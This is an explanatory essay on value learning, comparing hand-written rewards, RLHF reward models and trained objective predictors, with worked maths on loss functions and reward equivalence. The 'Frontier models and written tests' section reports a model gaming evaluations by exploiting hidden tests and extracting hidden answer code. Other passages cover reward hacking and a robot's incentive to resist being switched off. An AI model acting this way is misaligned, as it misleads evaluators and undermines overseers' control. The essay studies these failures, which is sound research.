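# Training AI agents to predict another agent's utility function as a route to value alignment

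## The proposal and the terms it uses

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want, even though nobody can write all of it down. One proposed approach is to train an AI to work out what other agents want. The designers place it among many simulated agents whose goals they already know, have it guess each agent's goal from the agent's behaviour, and correct its guesses. The hope is that, with enough practice, the AI learns to infer goals from behaviour in general and can then do the same with people.

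Suppose an agent moves around a simulated room collecting purple spheres, yellow cubes and black pyramids. Its designers have made it value a sphere at 3 points, a cube at 1 and a pyramid at −2. A second AI watches the agent cross the room for a sphere, pick up a cube on the way and steer around the pyramids, and it guesses values of 2, 1 and 0. The training program compares this guess with the true values. The guess is one point too low for spheres, correct for cubes and two points too high for pyramids, so the program adjusts the watching AI slightly to make its guess better in a similar scene. The process then repeats with another agent that has different values. The watching AI has to learn any useful rule, such as "an agent that walks around an object dislikes it", from these corrections, because nobody writes the rules for it.

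### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each possible action, based on what it has observed so far. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the environment, or to each action in a state, and the agent aims for a large total over time. A *utility function* assigns numbers to whole outcomes, so it ranks ways the world might turn out rather than scoring individual states or actions. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) starts with a reward function and uses trial and error to search for a policy that collects a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

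A *loss function* turns a system's errors into a single number, which is low when the system does well. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to lower that number in a neural network. It calculates which direction of change in each adjustable weight would reduce the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process.

The watching AI in the example is the *predictor*, and the agent it watches is the *target agent*. The target agent's *objective* is what it pursues, whether written as a reward function or a utility function. Its *baseline objective* is the one it has at the start, before the predictor can affect it. The usual alternative to this approach is a *hand-written reward*, a reward function that designers specify directly in code and that tends to leave out things they cared about.

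### The argument from Go

Aiyen, who put the idea in this form in a 2022 post, argued for it from the history of the board game Go. Strong players could not state rules for what makes a position good, or for whether a program should control the centre, capture stones, or build in the corners. Changing a single stone can also reverse the result of a game, whereas changing a single pixel makes no practical difference to a picture. Attempts to write the strategy down made little progress. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its builders had let gradient descent shape the network into something that won, without deciding what any particular neuron should represent.

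To a programmer, human values look similar to Go in that they are complicated, easy to get slightly wrong, and better understood by intuition than by definition. Alignment researchers had already objected to using machine learning to learn these values, arguing that a program too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to help, and that any small error in the values it learned would grow as it became more capable. Aiyen replied that both objections would have seemed just as convincing against AlphaGo, which worked.

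Aiyen pointed out an obvious problem with this proposal. Scoring a game of Go is trivial, even though winning one is hard. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in games between human masters, where the game record supplies the right answer, and then played against itself, where the rules determine the winner. Gradient descent therefore had a number to optimize at both stages. No routine exists that takes a description of a possible future and returns a number for how good it is by human values. If one did, the alignment problem would be mostly solved.

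So the analogy needs a loss, and Aiyen proposed measuring how well one agent predicts another's baseline objective. When the target agent is simulated, its designers chose the objective and can check the prediction against it. They can't do this for a human, so the proposal depends on the skill transferring from simulated agents to humans. AlphaGo didn't need this kind of transfer, since it trained on Go and then played Go.

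Petersen (2020) had already made the general argument in *Machines learning values* that when a task is too complex to program, the machine must learn it. Petersen traced this idea to Alan Turing and cited machine wins against professional Go players as evidence that the method works. Aiyen's post added a suggestion for what to train on. It reported no experiment, and Aiyen expected that a useful version would probably need breakthroughs nobody had yet conceived of.

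### XLand

Aiyen had in mind an existing environment called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a family of simulated 3D worlds that DeepMind built to train agents on a very wide range of games. Up to three players move around a landscape of floors and ramps among cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Software generates the landscapes and the goals.

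A goal in XLand is a logical formula over simple physical relations: being near something, on it, holding it or seeing it, and the negations of these. The formula lists one or more options, each a set of relations that must hold together, and the player satisfies the goal by satisfying any one option. The reward in state $s$ for a goal $\mathbf{g}$ is

$$r_{\mathbf{g}}(s)=\max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

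where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if the $j$-th relation of option $i$ holds in that state and 0 if it does not. The inner minimum is 1 only when every relation in an option holds, and the outer maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives the example of being near the purple cube or putting the yellow sphere on the red floor. That goal has two options with one relation each. If the sphere lies on the red floor while the player is nowhere near the cube, the options come to 0 and 1, and the player earns 1 for that moment. A player's task over a whole episode, which lasts 900 time steps or two minutes, is to keep its goal satisfied for as many steps as possible, with a discount for later ones.

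DeepMind's game environment is attractive for training a predictor because every player's objective exists as an exact formula, against which predictions can be checked. The games are also varied. According to DeepMind, the final generation of agents played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each player perceives its own goal but not those of its co-players, so it would have to infer theirs.

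DeepMind did not use XLand for this purpose. Its agents received a text description of their own goal and trained on the reward for achieving it. Stooke and colleagues note that, from the point of view of an agent in training, the other players' actions can count as part of how the environment changes from one step to the next, like a rolling ball. An agent was rewarded for knowing a co-player's goal only where that knowledge helped it win. Stooke and colleagues also observed that the trained agents had a habit of tagging any player that held an object relevant to their own goal, "irrespective of that player's intention". Tagging removes a player from the world for three seconds. This informal observation about one habit does not prove that the agents had no model of anyone else's goal, but it is what one would expect from agents that can score well without one. Aiyen's proposal would keep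 the environment and change what the agents train on.

### Two scores

The post combines two scores. The *prediction loss* measures how far the predicted objective is from the true one, and what is here called the *assistance reward* rates the predictor's actions by the target agent's objective. In the room with the spheres, a predictor might learn a lot by taking objects from the target agent to see which ones it tries to get back. The prediction loss alone would encourage this, so the assistance reward is needed to penalize the predictor when the target agent loses things it values. Aiyen's own example of the problem is an AI that dissects human brains to find out what people would have wanted.

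Both scores are based on the baseline objective, so that the predictor gains nothing by making the target agent easier to predict or to please. When a reader objected that training a powerful system to predict people was itself dangerous, Aiyen answered that this was why the predictor in the post was also scored on fulfilling the target agent's values.

### Earlier work on learning objectives

Researchers had been inferring objectives from behaviour for two decades by then. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard mathematical form, in which an observer watches an agent behave optimally and works out the reward function it is optimising. The paper presents three methods. Two assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, and the third uses a limited set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what a real observer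 has. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, so the methods use a heuristic to choose among them, preferring one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which credits the point to Russell, learning an agent's reward function is better than copying its behaviour because a reward function transfers better than a policy. For example, someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee can work out a new route when the coffee machine moves to another floor, while someone who has only memorised the colleague's old route is stuck. Aiyen has the predictor output an objective, and not merely the target agent's next move, for the same reason.

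The step from inferring an objective to acting on it came with Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner has the goal of maximising its expected reward, which is not a human goal, and that a very capable one would therefore often work at cross-purposes to people. He defined *value learners* instead: agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset, provided that someone tells them what counts as evidence about it. Petersen describes a version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted from Dewey's. The agent considers many candidate utility functions $U_i$ and values a possible world $w$ at

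$$\hat{U}(w)=\sum_i U_i(w)\,P(\nu(U_i)\mid w)$$

where $\nu(U_i)$ is the statement that $U_i$ is the correct one, and $P$ is the probability the agent gives that statement if the world is $w$.

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a person wants spheres and a 20 per cent chance that she wants cubes, and that these probabilities are the same whichever plan it follows. One plan yields ten spheres but crushes all the cubes, which is worth 10 if she wants spheres and −50 if she wants cubes. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. A slower plan yields six spheres and leaves the cubes alone, which is worth 6 if she wants spheres and 0 if she wants cubes, so its expected value is 4.8. The agent chooses the slower plan, although it is fairly sure the cubes do not matter. This kind of caution is a large part of why value learning appealed to people worried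 about powerful AI.

The difficulty is in specifying $\nu$, which has to define what makes a utility function the correct one and how observations bear on it. Petersen remarks that the scheme moves much of the original problem into that specification. (Bostrom also called the scheme "wildly computationally intractable".) Aiyen's proposal can be read as a way to avoid part of that specification. Designers would train the predictor on a great many agents paired with their true objectives, so that it learns what counts as evidence of an objective without being told.

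*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. First, a robot that learns from a person's behaviour that coffee is desirable will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the approach assumes that the person acts as if no robot were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn will slow down, explain and demonstrate. The paper instead proposes a two-player game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at first what the reward depends on. Later work calls such games *assistance games*. Aiyen's assistance reward has the same structure, with a simulated target agent in the human's place.

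One reader told Aiyen that the post had independently reinvented inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Aiyen first replied that IRL involves a human and an AI working together. That describes the 2016 game but not IRL in general, and another commenter pointed out that the term covers any attempt to infer an agent's goals from its actions.

Another reader offered a better defence. In IRL, the designers specify how a person with a given objective behaves, and the algorithm infers the objective from observed behaviour. Aiyen's scheme uses a model of agents to generate the training examples, but the trained network doesn't use that model when it infers a new person's objective. The same reader conceded that the designers still need a good model at the start, because a network trained on badly modelled agents will learn to infer the objectives of badly modelled agents. Aiyen then stated the aim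 more exactly, which was to train a network to learn the values of many different agents, and only afterwards to apply that skill to human values. Aiyen liked a comparison raised in the thread to a robot hand controller, which OpenAI had trained in many simulations with varied physics so that it could control a real hand without having been trained on one.

The proposal addresses the same problem as IRL, so the charge of reinvention is fair in that respect. The method differs because the predictor is trained on thousands of true reward functions, while an IRL algorithm is never given one. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much simulated agents have in common with people. One commenter immediately warned that a system trained to learn values in simulation might fail on humans. Aiyen replied that practice on a sufficient variety of other agents would hopefully be enough.

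## Hand-written rewards compared with learned objectives

A designer who wants $U$ writes a reward function $U'$ to represent it. The two usually agree in the situations the designer had in mind. But an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest under $U'$, including in situations the designer didn't consider, and it can easily settle on an outcome where $U'$ is very high and $U$ is low.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Russell and Norvig (2010), in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Suppose the room holds ten units of dirt, and it takes one minute to pick up a unit or to empty the bin onto the floor. A robot that cleans the room and stops earns 10 points. A robot that keeps emptying its bin and starting again earns 55 points in an hour, but leaves half of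 the dirt on the floor at the end. The owner would much prefer the first robot, but it scores far lower under $U'$.

Paying for a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning closes this loophole. It leaves others open, since the robot could throw out everything it finds on the floor, including the owner's keys. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a foolproof specification could require spelling out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. (An off switch is awkward for a similar reason: depending on how many points the designer gives to being switched off, the robot gains by pressing the switch itself or by stopping anyone else from pressing it.)

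A hand-written reward often fails only after an agent has optimised it heavily. Bengio and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimising the written reward $U'$ improves the true reward $U$ at first, because the two are correlated. Past some level of optimisation the correlation breaks down, and further gains in $U'$ make $U$ worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported this pattern in experiments. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true reward than weaker agents did, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. A reward function that has worked well with weak agents may therefore fail with a strong one.

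One remedy is to optimise less hard, for instance by choosing at random among the plans that score in the top few per cent. The other is to get a better $U'$. The case for learning objectives depends on whether a learned $U'$ is better than a hand-written one.

### How people miswrite rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well people with experience of reinforcement learning write rewards for a task whose true goal is known. They gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students, an hour each with a small grid game. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is for the agent to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and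 four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward of 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have encoded the task correctly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward, using the numbers to steer the agent's learning as well as to state the goal. Under an optimal policy, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the corners were opposite. This means that 16 participants (53 per cent) had failed to encode the task.

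One of the failed reward functions gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and 1 for being neither. Its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step. An agent that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing a point per step until it gets back. The participant who wrote this function had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, and 83 per cent of participants described doing something similar. But a learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, and only 30 per cent mentioned this. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that condition 0.5 points in their own reward function, which failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

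Trial and error also led participants to tune their rewards to the algorithm they happened to be using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

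The study used a single small game, and an hour is not long. The true goal could also be written as four numbers, unlike most things people want, so results would probably be worse on harder tasks. But the participants would have encoded the task correctly if they had written down the goal without changing it, so the study is better evidence against clever reward design than against hand-written rewards in general.

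### Frontier models and written tests

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

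The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest ones would be doubtful even without the cheating, because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

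Here $U$ is doing the work as asked and $U'$ is passing the automatic check, and the two readings differ by a factor of more than twenty. The check was a test, not a training reward, so the episode is evidence that a strong model will exploit a written score, but it does not show what in training produced this behavior. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

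Other models cheat much less. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often language models exploit loopholes while using software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0 per cent and still succeeded on more than 86 per cent of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-AI trained that model with reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards alone, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but one model is not enough to establish that this training caused the high exploit rate.

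### Learning the reward from ratings

Designers can train a network to predict what people would approve of and use its output as the reward, instead of writing $U'$ themselves. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a 2025 conference paper, Lukas describes such techniques as still the go-to way to align leading language models.

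Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the approach works with modern neural networks. Their system shows a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, gives a predicted reward to every moment of each clip. If these add up to $R_1$ for one clip and $R_2$ for the other, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

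$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the clip the person actually chose. With totals of 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses that clip and 1.31 if the person chooses the other. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to collect the predicted reward. Both processes continue at the same time, so people keep rating the agent's newest behaviour.

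The formula assumes that people choose the better clip more reliably as the difference between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. This changes the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent. Together, these assumptions form a small *behaviour model*, an account of how people with a given objective act, including their errors, which the designers had to supply.

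Christiano and colleagues' method needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they did not know how to write a suitable reward. People can recognise a good backflip even if they cannot define or perform one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state the underlying assumption more generally: for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They acknowledge that people need help to judge some outcomes, such as machine code and a new gene introduced into an ecosystem.

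A learned reward model is still a proxy, $U'$, that an agent can exploit. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from a test in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply. This is less likely if people keep rating the agent's behavior during training, because they can mark down each exploit as it appears, provided they notice it.

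### What a trained predictor leaves to its designers

Under Aiyen's proposal, people would only have to go about their lives where the predictor can observe them. Nobody would need to write a goal for the final user or provide ratings. The predictor could learn a great deal that nobody would think to write down or show to a rater. But the designers still have to specify several things, and each affects what the predictor will later conclude about a person.

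The training agents determine which connection between objectives and behaviour the predictor learns. If every simulated agent pursues its goal without mistakes, the predictor won't learn from them that a person who walks past the shop may want milk but have forgotten to buy it. The labels for the agents' objectives also have to be correct, and writing the reward by hand doesn't guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Labelling this agent "wants the coin" would have taught the predictor something false. An agent that plans directly from its objective avoids this problem, but its behaviour may look less like a person's.

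Designers also choose the goals. A predictor trained to output only XLand's formulas about physical relations could represent someone's wish to have the yellow sphere on the red floor, but not her wish to be asked first, because the formulas have no term for being asked.

The loss function determines how much each of the predictor's mistakes counts. If it treats all errors alike, it penalizes overrating someone's interest in cubes as much as an equally large error about something that person dreads. The observation channel, meaning the information the predictor receives, also limits what it can learn. If it receives only positions and movements, it cannot learn from spoken or written complaints.

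So designers have to specify a range of agents and goals instead of one goal. This is easier in one respect, because none of the training objectives has to be a good objective for people. Software can generate thousands of arbitrary ones, as XLand's does, whereas a hand-written reward has to capture its intended goal correctly. But errors become harder to find. Anyone can read a hand-written reward and look for loopholes, while a gap in the range of training agents may show up only when the predictor is used on a person whose behaviour those agents didn't cover.

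| | Hand-written reward | Reward model trained on human ratings | Objective inferred by a trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What designers specify** | The goal itself, in quantities a program can compute | What raters see, their instructions, and how their choices relate to reward | The training agents, their goals, the loss and the observation channel |
| **Data** | None for the reward, apart from trial runs to check it | Human judgements, renewed as the agent's behaviour changes | Many simulated agents with correct labels, then observations of the person |
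| **What it can express** | Whatever designers can define and measure | Whatever raters can recognise when they see it | Objectives that the output format allows and training prepared the predictor to recognise |
| **Typical failure** | The agent finds a high score that nobody wanted | The agent finds behaviour that the reward model overrates | The predictor misreads people who differ from the training agents |

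An inferred objective becomes another proxy, $U'$, once a system starts to maximise it. Behaviour often fits several objectives, and the predictor may infer the wrong one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* argues that a proxy reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. It suggests treating rewards learned by reward modelling or inverse reinforcement learning as aids to training rather than full specifications of what the system should do. The argument applies equally to a predictor's output.

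### Where hand-written rewards remain the better choice

In a game, the rules define success, so $U'$ can be $U$. A program that learned the goal of Go by watching people play could at best recover a rule that fits in a few lines of code, and it might get that rule slightly wrong.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules to check maths answers and running code against test cases wherever possible, on the grounds that such checks resist manipulation. A learned reward model scored creative writing, which has no definite right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

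METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a hand-written reward depends on a reliable check. An agent has little room to cheat when its final number is compared with a known answer, but it has more when its work is graded by software tests, especially if it can access them. A hand-written reward works well when a program can check what people actually care about and the agent cannot interfere with the check.

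Many systems need both kinds of reward. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 used rules for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for general requests. The preference data for helpfulness came from an earlier DeepSeek model that compared pairs of answers, so the raters need not be human. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It also added a hand-written reward for the share of words in the right language, because the model tended to mix languages while reasoning. This lowered performance slightly but made the text easier for people to read.

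## How a predicted objective is scored

Write $R$ for the true reward function of a randomly drawn target agent, $B$ for a record of its behaviour and $f(B)$ for the predictor's guess. Training lowers the average loss $\ell$ over many such agents:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{R,B}\big[\ell(f(B),R)\big]$$

The formula does not specify $\ell$. Researchers have used at least three versions, which differ in what the predictor must output and how much of its uncertainty it must report.

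### Three losses

A reward function over a large environment has too many values to write out, and it may not follow any formula that the designers could fill in. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, get around this by giving the predictor a state as an extra input and asking for the reward in that state alone. The loss is the *squared error* over $n$ sampled states:

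$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\hat R(s_j)-R(s_j)\big)^2$$

Designers can sample the states $s_j$ from anywhere a later system might go, including states the target agent never visited. The target agent's behaviour only has to show which goal it has.

If a few parameters $g$ describe the objective completely, the predictor can give a probability to each possible value of $g$. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one:

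$$-\log \hat p(g\mid B)$$

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) uses this *goal log loss*, among other terms, to train an assistant in the block-building game Minecraft. The goal $g$ is the blueprint of a house, and the network assigns a probability to each of ten block types at each location. If it assigns the correct type a probability of 0.1, equal to chance, the loss at that location is 2.30 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105 nats.

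The remaining option is to score predictions of what the agent does next. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, train an observer network this way. If $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in state $s_t$, the *behaviour log loss* is

$$-\log \hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t,B)$$

The true objective doesn't appear in this formula, so designers can compute the loss from people's recorded actions even though they can't look up people's objectives. The drawback is that knowing the objective lowers the loss only where it improves the forecast. Some of Rabinowitz and colleagues' agents had no objective and chose each move at random with fixed probabilities, so that one might nearly always go left. The network still learned to forecast these agents about as well as the ideal statistical method.

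### An apple or a pear

Suppose an agent wants either an apple or a pear, and each is equally likely beforehand. An agent that wants the apple walks towards it 90 per cent of the time and towards the pear otherwise. An agent that wants the pear walks towards the apple only 10 per cent of the time. The predictor sees the agent walk towards the apple. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it wants the apple is now

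$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9$$

To apply squared error, let the apple's true reward be 1 if the agent wants it and 0 if not, and let the predictor report its probability as the predicted reward. Before the agent moves, the best report is 0.5, with an expected log loss of 0.693 nats and an expected squared error of 0.25. After the agent walks towards the apple, the best report is 0.9. The expected log loss is then $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$ nats, and the expected squared error is $0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$. If the agent walks towards the pear instead, the best report is 0.1 and both expected losses are the same.

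| Reported probability of "apple" | Expected goal log loss (nats) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.098 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.10 |

Squared error and log loss are both lowest in expectation when the predictor reports the correct probability, but log loss penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. If a predictor always assigns probability 1 to its answer, a single mistake makes its log loss infinite, while the squared error for each mistake is bounded.

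The behaviour log loss measures knowledge of the objective only indirectly, as a second trip by the same agent shows. The predictor should expect the agent to walk towards the apple again with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, which gives an expected loss of 0.471 nats. A predictor that knew the objective for certain would still lose 0.325 nats, because the agent walks the wrong way one time in ten. Perfect knowledge of the objective would therefore remove less than a third of the expected loss, and the rest is due to the agent's unsteadiness.

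### What squared error leaves out

The best report under squared error is always an average. If $\mu(s)$ is the mean of the possible rewards in state $s$, weighted by their probabilities given the behaviour, then any prediction $x$ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-R(s))^2\mid B\big]=\big(x-\mu(s)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(R(s)\mid B\big)$$

The predictor can't change the variance, so it does best by setting $x=\mu(s)$, the *posterior mean*. For the apple, this mean is 0.9, and the remaining error is the variance, 0.09.

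Schwarzer and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on squared error approaches the posterior mean as its data grow, and that policies optimal for the predicted rewards approach the highest expected return the observed behaviour allows. They assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the posterior mean, that training finds the global minimum of the loss, that new agents come from the same distribution as the training agents, and that the labelled states cover the whole state space.

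An average is enough for choosing a policy because return is a weighted sum of rewards. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\pi)\mid B\big]=J_{\mu}(\pi)$$

so the policy with the highest return under the average reward function also has the highest average return. Dewey's value learner gives the same answer when its probabilities don't depend on its plan.

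The posterior mean is enough only if the system will learn nothing more before it acts. Suppose a predictor reports a reward of 0.5 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear. The agent may want exactly one of them, with each equally likely, or it may like both moderately. In the first case, a helper that waits to see which way the agent walks raises the expected value of the fruit it delivers from 0.5 to 0.9. In the second case, waiting gains nothing. The mean is the same in both cases, so a helper that receives only the mean cannot tell whether to wait.

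Goal log loss keeps this information because it trains the predictor to output probabilities, but in practice the output format limits how much of it the predictor can express. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft setting has more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, too many to list, so their network predicts each location separately. If it gives wood and stone a 50% chance each at two neighbouring locations, its output doesn't show whether the person wants the two blocks to match.

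### Objectives that look different but are equivalent

For the agent that values spheres at 3, cubes at 1 and pyramids at −2, a predictor that guesses 30, 10 and −20 has the preferences exactly right, but its mean squared error is 378. A predictor that guesses −0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 has every preference backwards, but its error is only 4.76. Training on squared error would strongly favour the second predictor.

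Multiplying a reward function by a positive number changes none of the agent's choices. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't either, provided the episode runs forever or has a fixed length. (If the agent can end the episode early, a bonus for every step is a reason to stay.) A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and pays the agent for moving to a higher one. With discount factor $\gamma$, the new reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

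$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Adding these bonuses along a path cancels the potential of each intermediate state, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over an endless discounted path, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. A designer can therefore reward a robot for every step towards the door and penalize it for every step back without changing which route is best.

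*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, which includes constant shifts when rewards are discounted. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Sharing an optimal policy in one environment is a much weaker property. In the paper's example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns the ranking A, C, B. The system correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

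In a known environment, one more change to the reward function is harmless. Suppose a step onto ice lands the agent left or right with equal probability. A reward of 2 for left and 0 for right is then equivalent to a reward of 1 for either, because the agent cannot control where it lands and the expected reward is 1 in both cases. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) calls this change *S′-redistribution*. Two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution.

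Training on differences between values, rather than on the values themselves, is a simple partial remedy. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study one-step choices in which the reward is a part that depends on the action plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the situation. Suppose a hungry agent values an apple at 11 and a pear at 10, and a predictor gives 1 and 0. The squared error is 100 for each fruit, but the squared error on the difference is zero because both differences are 1, and only the difference matters for choosing. Lee and colleagues prove that when the predictor chooses from a finite set of candidate functions, training on differences removes the error term caused by the situation-dependent amount. For linear predictors, neither method is always better, because differencing can increase the variance of the estimate. Differencing also doesn't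 correct errors of scale, and it handles shaping only for a single step.

Multiplying one agent's rewards by 100 does not change that agent's choices, but it does change the posterior mean. Suppose the agent wants the apple with probability 0.9 and the pear with probability 0.1, and the training labels give apple-lovers a reward of 1 for their fruit and pear-lovers a reward of 100 for theirs. The mean reward is 0.9 for the apple and 10 for the pear, so a helper that maximises mean reward should bring the pear. Behaviour that depends only on each agent's preferences cannot show whether 100 was the right number. Designers decide this, perhaps unknowingly, when they choose the units of the labels.

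### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' answer to the problem of equivalent objectives is a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It works in two steps. The first replaces each reward function by a standard version from which any shaping has disappeared:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently from distributions that the designers pick. A higher potential at $s$ lowers the reward for this step out of $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. A similar cancellation occurs at $s'$, and the last term removes constants.

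The second step compares the standard versions by their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the guess of 30, 10 and −20 now has a distance of 0 from the truth. The reversed guess has a distance of 1, the maximum.

EPIC also detects differences that a trial run would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid with a cliff. An agent that never slips takes the same route under both, so a trial run would suggest that the functions are equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, and on a slippery grid the two functions have different best routes.

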